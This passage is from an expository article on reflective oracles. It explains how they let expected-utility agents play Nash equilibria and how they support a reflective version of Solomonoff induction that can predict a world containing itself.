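The freedom to assign the looping probability to either output is essential. Suppose a machine repeatedly queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 until it gets the answer 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 0 with any positive probability, the machine almost surely gets a 0 eventually and outputs 1, so the oracle should always have answered 1. But if the oracle always answers 1, the machine runs forever without outputting anything. If the definition required the answer 0 whenever the probability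 of outputting 1 is below the threshold, no answer, even a randomized one, would be consistent. The machine's probability of outputting 1 jumps from one to zero when the oracle's probability of answering 1 reaches one, so the graph isn't closed. Under the actual definition, the oracle can answer 1 every time.

Meulemans and colleagues give up this freedom in a related construction, the reflective universal inductor. Their oracle answers queries about the predictions of one mixture over all the machines that use it, and looping machines add nothing to the mixture. They prove that such an oracle exists, but they have to require each machine to set a maximum number of oracle calls before producing each output bit, without consulting the oracle. This rules out the machine that keeps querying until it gets a 0. It also limits agents using this oracle to planning a finite number of steps ahead,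 whereas a reflective oracle allows planning over an infinite future.

### Choosing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove something stronger than existence. For any oracle $O$ and any set of queries $R$, there is an oracle that meets the reflective conditions for every query in $R$ and gives the same answers as $O$ to every other query. The proof changes only for queries outside $R$, where the updated value is now the probability that $O$ answers 1, whatever the guess was. This constant passes all the tests above, so the theorem still applies.

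The answers chosen in advance may be wrong. For example, we could require the oracle to always answer 1 to the liar machine's query about itself. The liar machine then always outputs 0, which makes that answer false, but the oracle can still be right about everything else. For instance, when the query's threshold is 0.3, it correctly answers that the liar machine's probability of outputting 1 is below 0.3.

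To get an oracle that is right about everything, we have to choose correct answers and make sure they stay correct when we use the theorem to fill in the others. Wyeth and colleagues do this with a set of machines that only query the oracle about machines in the same set. The remaining answers can't affect what these machines do, so if the chosen answers are correct for the set, they stay correct. Without this restriction, a machine outside the set could influence one inside it, and the answer we fill in about the outside machine might make a chosen answer false. They compare filling in the remaining answers to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

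The machine that outputs the oracle's answer about itself forms such a set on its own. We can choose 0, 1/2 or 1 as its probability of outputting 1. Each choice extends to a complete reflective oracle, which proves the earlier claim that all three values occur.

The machine that loops forever on every input also forms such a set, so we can freely choose its cutoffs. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability measure over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, since a binary search can recover the measure from the cutoffs.

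This works even for measures that no ordinary program can compute. For example, we can number all programs and set the looping machine's cutoff on inputs of length $n$ to 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. A single query at threshold 1/2 then reveals whether program $n$ halts. So some reflective oracles contain this information, in answers that the reflective conditions leave open. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no single machine solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

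However, every reflective oracle leaves most measures uncomputable. We can number all the machines because each has a finite description, and with a given oracle each computes at most one measure. But Georg Cantor showed that no numbered list can contain every infinite sequence of bits, and each such sequence corresponds to a measure that gives it probability one.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can calculate a measure's probabilities to any requested precision, then a single machine produces that measure whichever reflective oracle it uses. They leave open whether any other measure is computable with every reflective oracle.

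### More than two outputs, and separate types of output

The original proof covers only outputs of 0 and 1, but an agent may have more than two actions. Applying the proof to each action separately wouldn't ensure that the actions' cutoffs sum to one.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem by making each guess, $\mathrm{eval}(M)$, a probability distribution over the possible outputs instead of a single number. With three outputs, these distributions form a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. If a machine halts with one of these outputs, its updated value is the corresponding corner. Coin flips and oracle calls produce weighted averages of points in the triangle, which are also in the triangle. The cutoffs therefore always sum to one, and since the triangle is convex and compact, the rest of the proof needs almost no changes.

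Meulemans and colleagues instead handle many actions by writing each one as a string of bits. Three actions could have the codes 0, 10 and 11. The oracle then only has to complete one bit at a time, and the probabilities of the three codes automatically sum to one. The larger alphabet is therefore mainly a convenience, since it saves translating every action and observation into bits.

A further problem arises when an agent interacts with an environment. Suppose the agent can move left or right, and the environment shows it red, green or blue. If all five symbols belonged to one alphabet, the oracle could assign a looping agent's missing probability to blue, which is not an action. Using one oracle for actions and another for observations would not work as it stands. The agent may use predictions of the environment, which contains other agents, so each oracle would have to answer queries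 about machines that use the other.

Wyeth and colleagues instead use one oracle with typed symbols. For every machine, $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ now contains two distributions, one over actions and one over observations, and each sums to one. A query names a symbol, and the symbol's type determines which distribution the answer is about. The oracle treats an output of the wrong type like a failure to halt. Suppose a machine outputs left with probability 0.5 and blue with probability 0.3, and otherwise loops. Its completed distribution over actions gives left at least 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 between left and right in some way. Its completed distribution over observations gives blue at least 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 among the three colors in some way. The same method works with any finite number of types, so players in a game can have different sets of actions and still share one oracle.

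## How does the oracle lead players to a Nash equilibrium?

With a reflective oracle, an agent can find its best action by making a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues designed an agent that does this and proved that several such agents in the same world always play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent chooses its best action given correct predictions about the others, without being programmed to look for an equilibrium.

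### An agent that makes one query

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a program $W$ that simulates the world, so that $W(a)$ returns the outcome if the agent takes action $a$. This program can flip coins and query the oracle, and it may contain other agents. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, $W$ first picks one at random according to the agent's probabilities. A utility function $u$ assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1.

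The agent can't estimate an action's expected utility by running $W$ many times, because another agent inside $W$ might be doing the same, and then neither would finish. It could approximate the two expected utilities with a binary search, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search can't handle ties because it can't establish that two values are exactly equal.

A single query avoids both problems. Let $E$ be a machine that runs $W(1)$ and $W(0)$ once each, and then outputs 1 with probability

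$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}$$

and 0 otherwise. The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so this number always lies between 0 and 1. If $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, the overall probability that $E$ outputs 1 is

$$P(E=1)=\frac12+\frac{U(1)-U(0)}{2}.$$

The agent queries the oracle about $E$ at threshold 1/2, without ever running $E$. It takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if the answer is 0.

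If action 1 is better, $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, the probability is below 1/2 and the oracle must answer 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions maximize expected utility. So the agent maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agent's query.

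For example, suppose action 0 pays \$20 (utility 1) and action 1 pays \$15 (utility 0.75). Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers 0, and so the agent takes action 0 and gets \$20.

This agent follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between causes and evidence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause it to. So that the agent counts only the effects of its action, $W(a)$ changes only the action and what the action affects. If the agent were a robot inside a simulated physical world, $W(a)$ would replace the output signal of the robot's decision-making component with $a$ and let the simulation continue.

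Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has this program. They require only that $W(a)$ matches the real world when $a$ is the action the agent takes, which leaves open what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Their theorem therefore shows only how to choose an action given a causal model.

An agent with more than two actions uses the oracle to compare actions 0 and 1, then the winner with action 2, then that winner with action 3, and so on. However the oracle breaks ties, the current winner is always at least as good as every action already compared, so the final winner is a best action. Random tie-breaking can produce any mixture that an equilibrium needs. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move with probability 1/3, which makes all three moves equally good. The oracle can produce this mixture by choosing between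 rock and paper with equal probability, then choosing scissors over the winner with probability 1/3.

### Several agents in one world

The world program $F$ now takes one action from each of $n$ agents and returns an outcome. For agent $i$, the program $W_i(a)$ runs $F$ with $a$ as agent $i$'s action, and gets the other actions by running the other agents' programs. Each of those programs makes one query and halts, so nothing loops. Agent 1's query is about a machine $E_1$ that contains agent 2's program, and agent 2's query is about a machine $E_2$ that contains agent 1's program. Quining makes this mutual reference possible.

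In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and suppose that Odd plays heads with probability $q$. Even's expected winnings are $q$ for heads and $1-q$ for tails, so Even's machine outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{q-(1-q)+1}{2}=q.$$

This is the probability that Odd plays heads. By the same calculation, if Even plays heads with probability $p$, Odd's machine outputs 1 with probability $1-p$. Even therefore tries to copy Odd while Odd tries to do the opposite of Even, which is the liar machine's problem with two players. The only consistent answer is again for both to play heads with probability 1/2.

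Even doesn't flip a coin against every opponent, though. If Odd is a simple program that always plays heads, Even's machine always outputs 1, so Even plays heads and wins every time.

Agent $i$ takes action 1 with probability $s_i$, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to its query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general theorem that the strategies $s_1,\dots,s_n$ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' $n$ queries. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies. As shown above, a single agent meets this condition exactly when the oracle is reflective on its query, and applying this to every agent gives the theorem. Players in a Nash equilibrium must also randomize independently, and they do here because separate oracle calls are independent.

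Since a reflective oracle always exists, the theorem implies that every such game has at least one equilibrium. Conversely, if $F$ only reads payoffs from a table, every equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. To construct this oracle, we first set its answers to the $n$ queries to the equilibrium probabilities. The machines in these queries only consult the oracle about each other, so the extension result from the previous section lets us fill in the other answers without changing these.

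A less symmetric game shows how the oracle finds the right probabilities. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if both play heads and 1/2 if both play tails. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 if the choices differ.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the players' probabilities of heads. Player 1 expects $s_2$ from heads and $(1-s_2)/2$ from tails. Player 2 expects $1-s_1$ from heads and $s_1$ from tails. Their machines therefore output 1 with probabilities

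$$P(E_1=1)=\frac{3s_2+1}{4},\qquad P(E_2=1)=1-s_1.$$

If $s_2$ were above 1/3, the first probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always tell player 1 to play heads. Player 2 would then always play tails, which makes $s_2$ zero. If $s_2$ were below 1/3, player 1 would always play tails and player 2 would always play heads, which makes $s_2$ one. So $s_2$ must be 1/3. The oracle can randomize for player 2 only if $P(E_2=1)$ is exactly 1/2, so $s_1$ must be 1/2.

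Player 2's probability of 1/3 depends only on player 1's payoffs. If player 1 got 1 instead of 1/2 when both play tails, the game would be Matching Pennies, and player 2 would play heads half the time, even though its own payoffs would be the same. Player 2 gains nothing by choosing 1/3, since heads and tails each give it an expected payoff of 1/2. It plays heads a third of the time only because the oracle answers its query that way, which the oracle must do because any other probability would make some answer wrong.

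### From queries back to games

Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues take a finite set of $n$ queries and construct a game whose equilibria give reflective answers to all of them. The set must be closed, meaning its machines only make queries that are also in the set, and bounded, meaning no machine in it calls the oracle more than some fixed number of times, $B$. The game has $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two actions.

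Each query has one main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. The main player's payoff for playing 0 is the query's threshold, and its average payoff for playing 1 is the probability that the machine outputs 1. It therefore plays 1 if that probability is above the threshold and 0 if that probability is below.

Computing the second payoff requires simulating the machine, which queries the oracle. The main player's action can't serve as the oracle's answer. With the liar machine, playing 1 would make the simulated machine output 0, for a payoff of 0, while playing 0 gives the threshold of 1/2. The main player would therefore always play 0, which is not a reflective answer. The simulation needs an answer that has the same probability as the main player's action but doesn't change when the main player switches actions.

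Copy players provide these answers, and auxiliary players keep the copies accurate. The liar machine makes one call in one query, so it needs one copy player and one auxiliary player.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | 1/2 for playing 0; for playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and nothing otherwise |
| Copy | 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, otherwise 0 |

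Let $x$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the main player and the copy play 1. The auxiliary player expects $(1-x)c$ from playing 0 and $x(1-c)$ from playing 1, and the first exceeds the second by $c-x$. If $c$ were larger than $x$, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copy would then always play 0 to match it, so $c$ would be zero and could not be larger than $x$. If $c$ were smaller than $x$, the auxiliary player and the copy would always play 1, so $c$ would be one and could not be smaller than $x$. Therefore, $c=x$ in every equilibrium.

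The main player now expects $1-x$ from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. If $x$ were above 1/2, the player would prefer to play 0, and if $x$ were below 1/2, it would prefer to play 1, so $x=1/2$, as in the oracle's answer to the liar machine.

If machines call the oracle up to $B$ times, each main player needs $B$ copies, because repeated calls have to give independent answers. Each copy needs its own auxiliary player, so the total is $n(2B+1)$ players. The two-player game above gives two queries, and each player's machine calls the oracle twice, once for each action it tries. Turning these queries back into a game produces a larger game with ten players.

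John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, so this construction proves, without the infinite-dimensional theorem, that reflective answers exist for any such set of queries. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the answers. The construction does not produce a whole reflective oracle, which has to answer infinitely many queries, including queries about machines with no limit on their calls.

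### Which equilibrium do the agents play?

Many games have several equilibria. Suppose both players get 1 if both play heads, 1/2 if both play tails, and nothing if they differ. Both playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both playing tails. In a third equilibrium, each plays heads with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of only 1/3. Each equilibrium comes from at least one reflective oracle, so there are at least three reflective oracles. The agents' programs are the same with all of them.

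If the oracle leads both agents to play tails, they can't reach the better outcome, even though each can work out that both would gain if both played heads. Each correctly predicts that the other will play tails, and the best reply to tails is tails. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other, which all the players then know.

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed choosing the oracle so that the players do well. He introduced the idea in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that, when several outcomes are consistent, picks one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the coordination game, a cooperative oracle would make both players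 play heads.

Such an oracle still has to answer correctly, so it can only choose among consistent outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One-query agents defect with every reflective oracle, so a cooperative one can't help them, but it can help other kinds of agents. For example, if each player cooperates with the same probability as the other, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the oracle chooses full cooperation.

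Pareto optimality needs adjustment before it can apply to all machines at once, because for every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function. Any change that helps the first hurts the second, so every reflective oracle counts as Pareto optimal. Garrabrant's solution starts with a group of players who only query the oracle about each other, fixes an outcome that is Pareto optimal for that group, and then moves on to the players who depend on that group. A bystander who wants both prisoners to defect has no influence, because neither prisoner's program refers to the bystander.

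A later post in the series shows that this procedure can fail with infinitely many players. In one example, the players form an endless line with no first member, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each must output 1 half as often as the player before it, unless that player never outputs 1, in which case any probability is acceptable. If some player is the first to output 1 with positive probability, the player before it would have gained by being first instead. No outcome is optimal, so Garrabrant also accepts outcomes that are limits of optimal ones. In this example, that allows the outcome in which nobody ever outputs 1.

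A commenter on the same post raised a more practical problem. Suppose the bystander must choose which prisoner gets a bonus of $10^{-10}$. All three now depend on each other, so the bystander's wish for defection counts in full, although its influence is negligible. Garrabrant agreed, and said that he and his collaborators had not found a better notion of dependence. Pareto optimality also often leaves several outcomes to choose from. Another post in the series gives the example of a player who always cooperates, where every consistent outcome is Pareto optimal and the rule doesn't determine which to pick.

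The original proofs concerned players' strategies, not oracles. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* reports a translation of the existence proof to the space that reflective-oracle proofs usually use. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that reaches a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any finite number of players and moves. Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject.

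*Reflective oracles and superationality* keeps an ordinary reflective oracle and changes the agents instead. An agent uses the oracle to estimate its own strategy and the other player's. If a small change in both strategies would benefit both players, the agent makes its part of the change with a small probability. This would make the oracle's answers about the agent wrong, so those answers can be correct only at outcomes that no such change improves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these agents reach an approximately Pareto-optimal outcome. However, the simplest version also cooperates with a player that always defects, so the post adds a rule that the agent protects itself if it would otherwise get less than it can guarantee.

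These agents can still get stuck at tails in the coordination game because small changes lower their payoffs. If both always play tails, each gets 0.5. If both instead play heads a tenth of the time, each expects only 0.415 because their choices sometimes don't match. According to the post, the same problem occurs in the stag hunt, a similar game, and an agent willing to accept a temporary loss could escape, but would do worse against a player who never changes strategy.

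### Self-ratification

The requirement that predictions and choices fit together has a precedent in the decision-theoretic idea of self-ratification, which the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discussed in a 1998 handbook chapter. An action self-ratifies if it still has the best causal consequences once the agent takes into account what choosing it reveals about the world. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with players of Matching Pennies who predict each other accurately. If Even settles on heads, that is evidence that Odd has predicted heads and will play tails, so Even would rather play tails. Choosing tails fails in the same way, but flipping a coin self-ratifies.

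The reflective conditions place similar constraints on all the players' strategies together, but these constraints apply to probabilities, not to individual moves. When a random answer from the oracle makes Even play heads, Even learns nothing about Odd's move, because Odd's answer comes from a separate call. Even therefore has no reason to change its move after seeing the answer.

### Are players still special?

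Fallenstein and colleagues use the one-query agent to avoid game theory's special treatment of players. The agent queries the oracle about a world program, and other agents appear only as parts of that program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems an agent faces when it is part of its own world, also credits reflective oracles with letting us model agents like everything else in the environment.

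The agent is still treated specially, because $W(a)$ has to specify where its action enters the world. A more serious objection is that the oracle now coordinates the players. *Embedded Agency* criticizes Nash equilibria for avoiding paradox "just by telling the agents what the world looks like", and a reflective oracle does much the same. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that players have a reason to follow any particular equilibrium. They point out that someone whose opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually played rock might sensibly play paper. The one-query agent doesn't need evidence from past play, because the oracle already gives it the opponent's exact probabilities. How agents could learn those probabilities from repeated play is a separate problem.

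The result still has content despite this objection, because the reflective conditions only require correct answers about machines, with no reference to players, payoffs or equilibria. One can then prove that agents who maximize expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, which classical game theory often just assumes. But correct answers alone don't explain why the players expect the same equilibrium. Suppose that, in the coordination game, player 1 uses an oracle that leads both players to heads, and player 2 uses one that leads both to tails. Both oracles are reflective and each player makes the best choice according to its own, but player 1 plays heads, player 2 plays tails, and neither gets anything.

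## How can Solomonoff induction predict a world that contains it?

The one-query agent starts out with a program for its world, but a predictor usually has to learn from experience which program it faces. Solomonoff induction is the standard account of how an ideal predictor would do this. It fails in a world that responds to its predictions, because no such world is among its hypotheses. At the end of their paper on game theory, Fallenstein and colleagues suggested using all the machines that use a reflective oracle as the hypotheses, and building the predictor as one of those machines. A world that contains the predictor is then one of the hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues carried this out in their 2015 talk on Solomonoff induction and AIXI, under the name reflective Solomonoff induction.

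### A predictor among its own hypotheses

A hypothesis here is an oracle machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next bit. Some of these machines loop forever, so the predictor replaces each machine $M$ with a machine $N$ that almost surely halts. $N$ runs the usual binary search for the cutoff of $M$, but flips a fair coin after each answer. If the coin lands heads, $N$ outputs that answer and halts; otherwise it continues the search.

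If $M$ has cutoff 0.3, the successive answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3. $N$ stops at the $k$th answer with probability $2^{-k}$, so it outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac1{32}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots=0.3.$$

$N$ therefore has exactly the completed probabilities of $M$, and it needs only two coin flips on average.

To predict the bit that follows a string $x$, the predictor uses rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a conditional distribution. It picks a machine at random according to the prior weights and has that machine's halting version generate a string as long as $x$. If the string equals $x$, the predictor outputs the machine's next bit. Otherwise it starts over.

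Suppose there are only three hypotheses: a fair coin with weight 1/2, "always 1" with weight 1/4, and "always 0" with weight 1/4. After the string 11, the probability that a round selects the fair coin and produces a match is $\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac18$. The probability for "always 1" is 1/4, since it always matches, and for "always 0" it is 0. Among rounds that match, the selected machine is therefore "always 1" two thirds of the time and the fair coin one third of the time, so the predictor outputs 1 with probability $\frac23+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac56$. Bayes' rule gives the same number. In general, if $m(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ is the mixture over all completed hypotheses $\nu$, the predictor outputs 1 with probability $m(x1)/m(x)$.

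The full list of machines includes one that flips a fair coin for each bit and so can generate any string. Every round therefore has the same positive chance of a match, and the predictor halts with probability one. Since the predictor is an oracle machine, it appears on its own list of hypotheses, and any other machine can query the oracle about it.

### A world that does the opposite

The first section described a world that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely. With a reflective oracle, this world is a simple machine that queries the oracle about the predictor at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer.

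Suppose the predictor gives this world a probability of 0.1, and its other hypotheses together give a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1. Whatever the world does, the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is at least $0.9\cdot0.9=0.81$. The oracle must therefore answer 1, so the world outputs 0. The predictor had given that outcome a probability of 0.19, while the contrary world had given it a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the contrary world rises to $0.1/0.19$, or about 0.53.

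Now suppose the other hypotheses favor 1 just as strongly at the next step. If the world were certain to output 0, the predictor's probability of 1 would be about 0.43, so the oracle would have to answer 0, which would make the world output 1. If the world were certain to output 1, the predictor's probability of 1 would be about 0.95, and the world would output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle has to randomize, which requires the predictor's probability to be exactly 1/2. This happens when the world outputs 1 with probability 0.14. As the predictor becomes more certain that it faces the contrary world, the world's probability of outputting 1 has to approach 1/2.

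The general theorem from the talk is that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones in any world that a machine with the oracle can produce, including this one. The old contradiction disappears because the world's output is now random. Dominance requires the predictor to give each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the world gives it. A world that behaves almost like a fair coin gives every long string a tiny probability, so the predictor's probability for that string can be tiny too.

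### The trouble with the simplicity prior

Rejection sampling works if the predictor can pick machines with the right probabilities. This is easy if, for example, the $n$th machine on the list has weight $2^{-n}$. But the usual simplicity prior gives a hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. Descriptions are written in a language where no complete description is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights to at most one. No algorithm can calculate $K(\nu)$. A search for shorter and shorter descriptions can approximate each weight from below, but it can't determine how far the approximation is from the true weight.

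Meulemans and colleagues note that a computable prior would be enough if we only wanted the predictions to converge. The simplicity prior matters because it lets the predictor learn simple worlds with few errors. But a comment on the post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that rejection sampling doesn't work with this prior's weights. Suppose the weights sum to 0.9. A program that picks each hypothesis with the right probability then has a 10% chance of never picking one, and the sampler runs this risk in every round. If the mixture gives $x$ a probability of 0.001, the sampler reaches a match before it gets stuck with probability $0.001/(0.1+0.001)$, or about 1%. The oracle could fill in the other 99% of the prediction arbitrarily, and the problem is worse for longer strings.

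Calculating $m(x1)/m(x)$ directly fails too, because the estimated ratio can fall when the lower bound on the denominator rises. With lower bounds of 0.02 for the numerator and 0.03 for the denominator, the ratio is 2/3. If further search raises the second bound to 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.4. A machine can produce an output with a given probability if its estimates of that probability only ever rise. It draws a random point between 0 and 1, assigns more of the interval to each output as the estimates rise, and halts when the point lies in an assigned part. If an estimate falls, the machine can't take back part of the interval, because it might already have halted there.

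Kusum explains that an ordinary oracle with fixed answers doesn't solve this problem, because the best mixture over machines with such an oracle has conditional probabilities that none of those machines can compute. Moving up the hierarchy of oracles recreates the problem at the next level.

### Dividing by its own predictions

Wyeth and colleagues solved the problem with a machine $Q$ that divides by its own completed predictions instead of by $m(x)$. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that $Q$'s completion gives to the string $x$. On input $x$, the machine obtains its own code by quining and outputs the bit $b$ with probability

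$$\lambda_Q^O(b\mid x)=\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)}{\xi(x)}.$$

A binary search can find $\xi(x)$ to any precision, from above and below. Dividing a lower bound on the numerator by an upper bound on the denominator gives an estimate of the ratio that never has to be revised downward, so $Q$ can sample from the ratio.

$\xi(x)$ is the product of the completed predictions for the successive bits of $x$. Each prediction depends only on a string shorter than $x$, so the definition isn't circular. $Q$ queries the oracle about its own code instead of running itself, and the oracle answers even if $Q$ would loop.

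Dominance takes one line to prove. Completion never lowers an output's probability, so $\xi(b\mid x)\ge\lambda_Q^O(b\mid x)$, and therefore

$$\xi(xb)=\xi(x)\,\xi(b\mid x)\;\ge\;\xi(x)\cdot\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)}{\xi(x)}=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)\;\ge\;w_\nu\,\nu(xb).$$

The denominator cancels. The same inequality shows that $Q$'s two output probabilities never add up to more than one, as its definition requires. Their sum is $m(x)/\xi(x)$. For the empty string, this is the sum of the weights, which is at most one. For every longer string, it is at most one because the proof has just shown that $\xi(x)\ge m(x)$.

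For example, suppose the weights sum to 0.9 and the mixture gives probability 0.5 to the first bit being 1 and 0.4 to it being 0. $Q$ then outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.4, and loops forever with the remaining probability 0.1. The oracle may complete these probabilities to 0.58 and 0.42. If the first bit is 1, $Q$ divides by 0.58 rather than 0.5 at the next step. So $\xi$ differs from both the mixture and the mixture rescaled to sum to 1, which would give 5/9 and 4/9. It is a proper probability measure that gives every string at least as much probability as the mixture does, and it belongs to the class of hypotheses it dominates.

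### What a world costs to learn

Dominance gives the reflective predictor the same guarantee that the first section stated for ordinary mixtures. Its total penalty is at most $-\log_2 w_\nu$ bits more than that of a forecaster who knew from the start that $\nu$ was true. If the true world has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. If that world is also deterministic, the informed forecaster has no penalty, so the predictor's total penalty is at most 100 bits. The predictor's penalty grows by at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

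In a random world, the same inequality limits the expected sum of the squared errors in the predictor's probabilities. By the calculation Kusum uses, a predictor in a world of weight $2^{-100}$ makes, on average, fewer than 3,500 errors larger than 0.1. The guarantee is weaker for more complex worlds. A world whose shortest description is a million bits long could take a million bits to learn.

Putting the predictor inside the world adds little to a hypothesis's complexity penalty. Suppose a rule of $k$ bits turns the predictor's forecasts into a hypothesis, as the contrary world's rule does. Kusum proves that this hypothesis has a weight of at least $2^{-k-C}$, where the constant $C$ is the same for every rule.

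### Learning part of a world

Kusum uses this result to show that the predictor can learn a regularity in a world without learning the whole world. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern, or an adversary chooses them. There may be no hypothesis that describes the whole sequence, so the bound above may not apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule, although a normalized version does learn it.

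The reflective predictor learns the rule because we can build a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. The hypothesis and the predictor then have the same penalty on the odd bits, so those bits cancel out when we compare their totals. The hypothesis has no penalty on the even bits, so the predictor's total penalty there is at most the length of the rule plus a constant. The argument works on every sequence that obeys the rule. It also extends to rules that give only a probability for the selected bits, or a range of probabilities. Lattimore and his co-authors had asked whether their result extends to such rules. Kusum answers yes for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

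A similar argument shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it kept giving probabilities close to 0.7, but a 1 followed only 60% of the time. A hypothesis that copied the predictor's forecasts but replaced 0.7 with 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits per forecast on average. After 10,000 forecasts it would be ahead by about 326 bits, and its lead would keep growing. Dominance caps the lead of any hypothesis, so the miscalibration can't continue forever. Kusum's actual proof adjusts forecasts less near the edges of the chosen range, because a machine can't determine exactly whether a probability lies on the boundary.

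### What looping programs contribute

In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a program that loops forever without output adds nothing to the mixture. In the reflective version, the oracle completes such a program to a full probability measure, and the definition doesn't determine which one. If the program is very short, this arbitrary measure gets a large weight. The oracle could complete the program to a sequence that no ordinary computer can produce, and the predictor would then treat that sequence as one of the simplest possible worlds.

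The oracle's completions of looping programs can distort predictions. Suppose that "always 1" has weight $2^{-12}$, and that a looping program, which the oracle happens to complete to a thousand 1s followed by 0s, has weight $2^{-10}$. After a thousand 1s, ignoring other hypotheses, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 4/5. If the next bit is 1, the predictor has a log loss of about 2.3 bits on that bit, and the looping program is permanently ruled out.

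Meulemans and colleagues consider this a conceptual drawback but acknowledge that it doesn't affect the guarantees for worlds that keep producing output. The penalty for such a mistake is already included in the 100 bits, or whatever the true world's weight allows. It does weaken the claim that the predictor favors simple explanations, because until the data rule out the looping programs, some of its preferences come from the choice of oracle rather than simplicity.

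### The reflective universal inductor

Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, builds the mixture into the oracle. A query no longer names a machine. It consists of a history $h$, a bit $b$ and a threshold $p$, and it asks whether the mixture's probability $\rho(b\mid h)$ is above $p$. The oracle must answer 1 if it is above and 0 if it is below, and it may randomize at equality. The mixture averages over machines that use this same oracle:

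$$\rho(h)=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M(h),\qquad \rho(b\mid h)=\frac{\rho(hb)}{\rho(h)}.$$

Here $\lambda_M(h)$ is the probability that $M$'s output starts with $h$. As in Solomonoff's original theory, a machine that loops stops contributing, and the lost probability isn't reassigned to either next bit. The two values of $\rho(b\mid h)$ may therefore sum to less than one. Machines don't have to calculate the denominator, because the oracle answers questions about the ratio itself.

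Before producing each output bit, a machine has to set a maximum number of oracle calls, $N$, without consulting the oracle. This makes the mixture vary continuously with the probabilities of the oracle's answers, as the existence proof requires. If each of those probabilities changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of an output bit that takes at most $N$ calls changes by at most $N\delta$. The contrary world satisfies the restriction because it makes one call per bit.

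Planning is harder under this restriction. An agent with a reflective oracle can describe an endless calculation as a machine and make a single query about it. An agent with the new oracle can only look up the mixture's predictions and must do the rest of the calculation itself. Ten calls give one probability to within 1/1000. With two actions and one-bit observations, looking three steps ahead involves 84 such probabilities, so 840 calls are enough, and the agent can set that limit in advance. Exact planning over an infinite future could take infinitely many calls. The agent can approach it only by looking further ahead and estimating probabilities more precisely as time passes, on a schedule it computes without the oracle.

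| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries** | About any machine that uses the oracle | Only about the mixture's predictions |
| **Looping machines** | Add arbitrary predictions | Add nothing |
| **Calls per output bit** | Unlimited | At most a number set in advance |
| **Priors** | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
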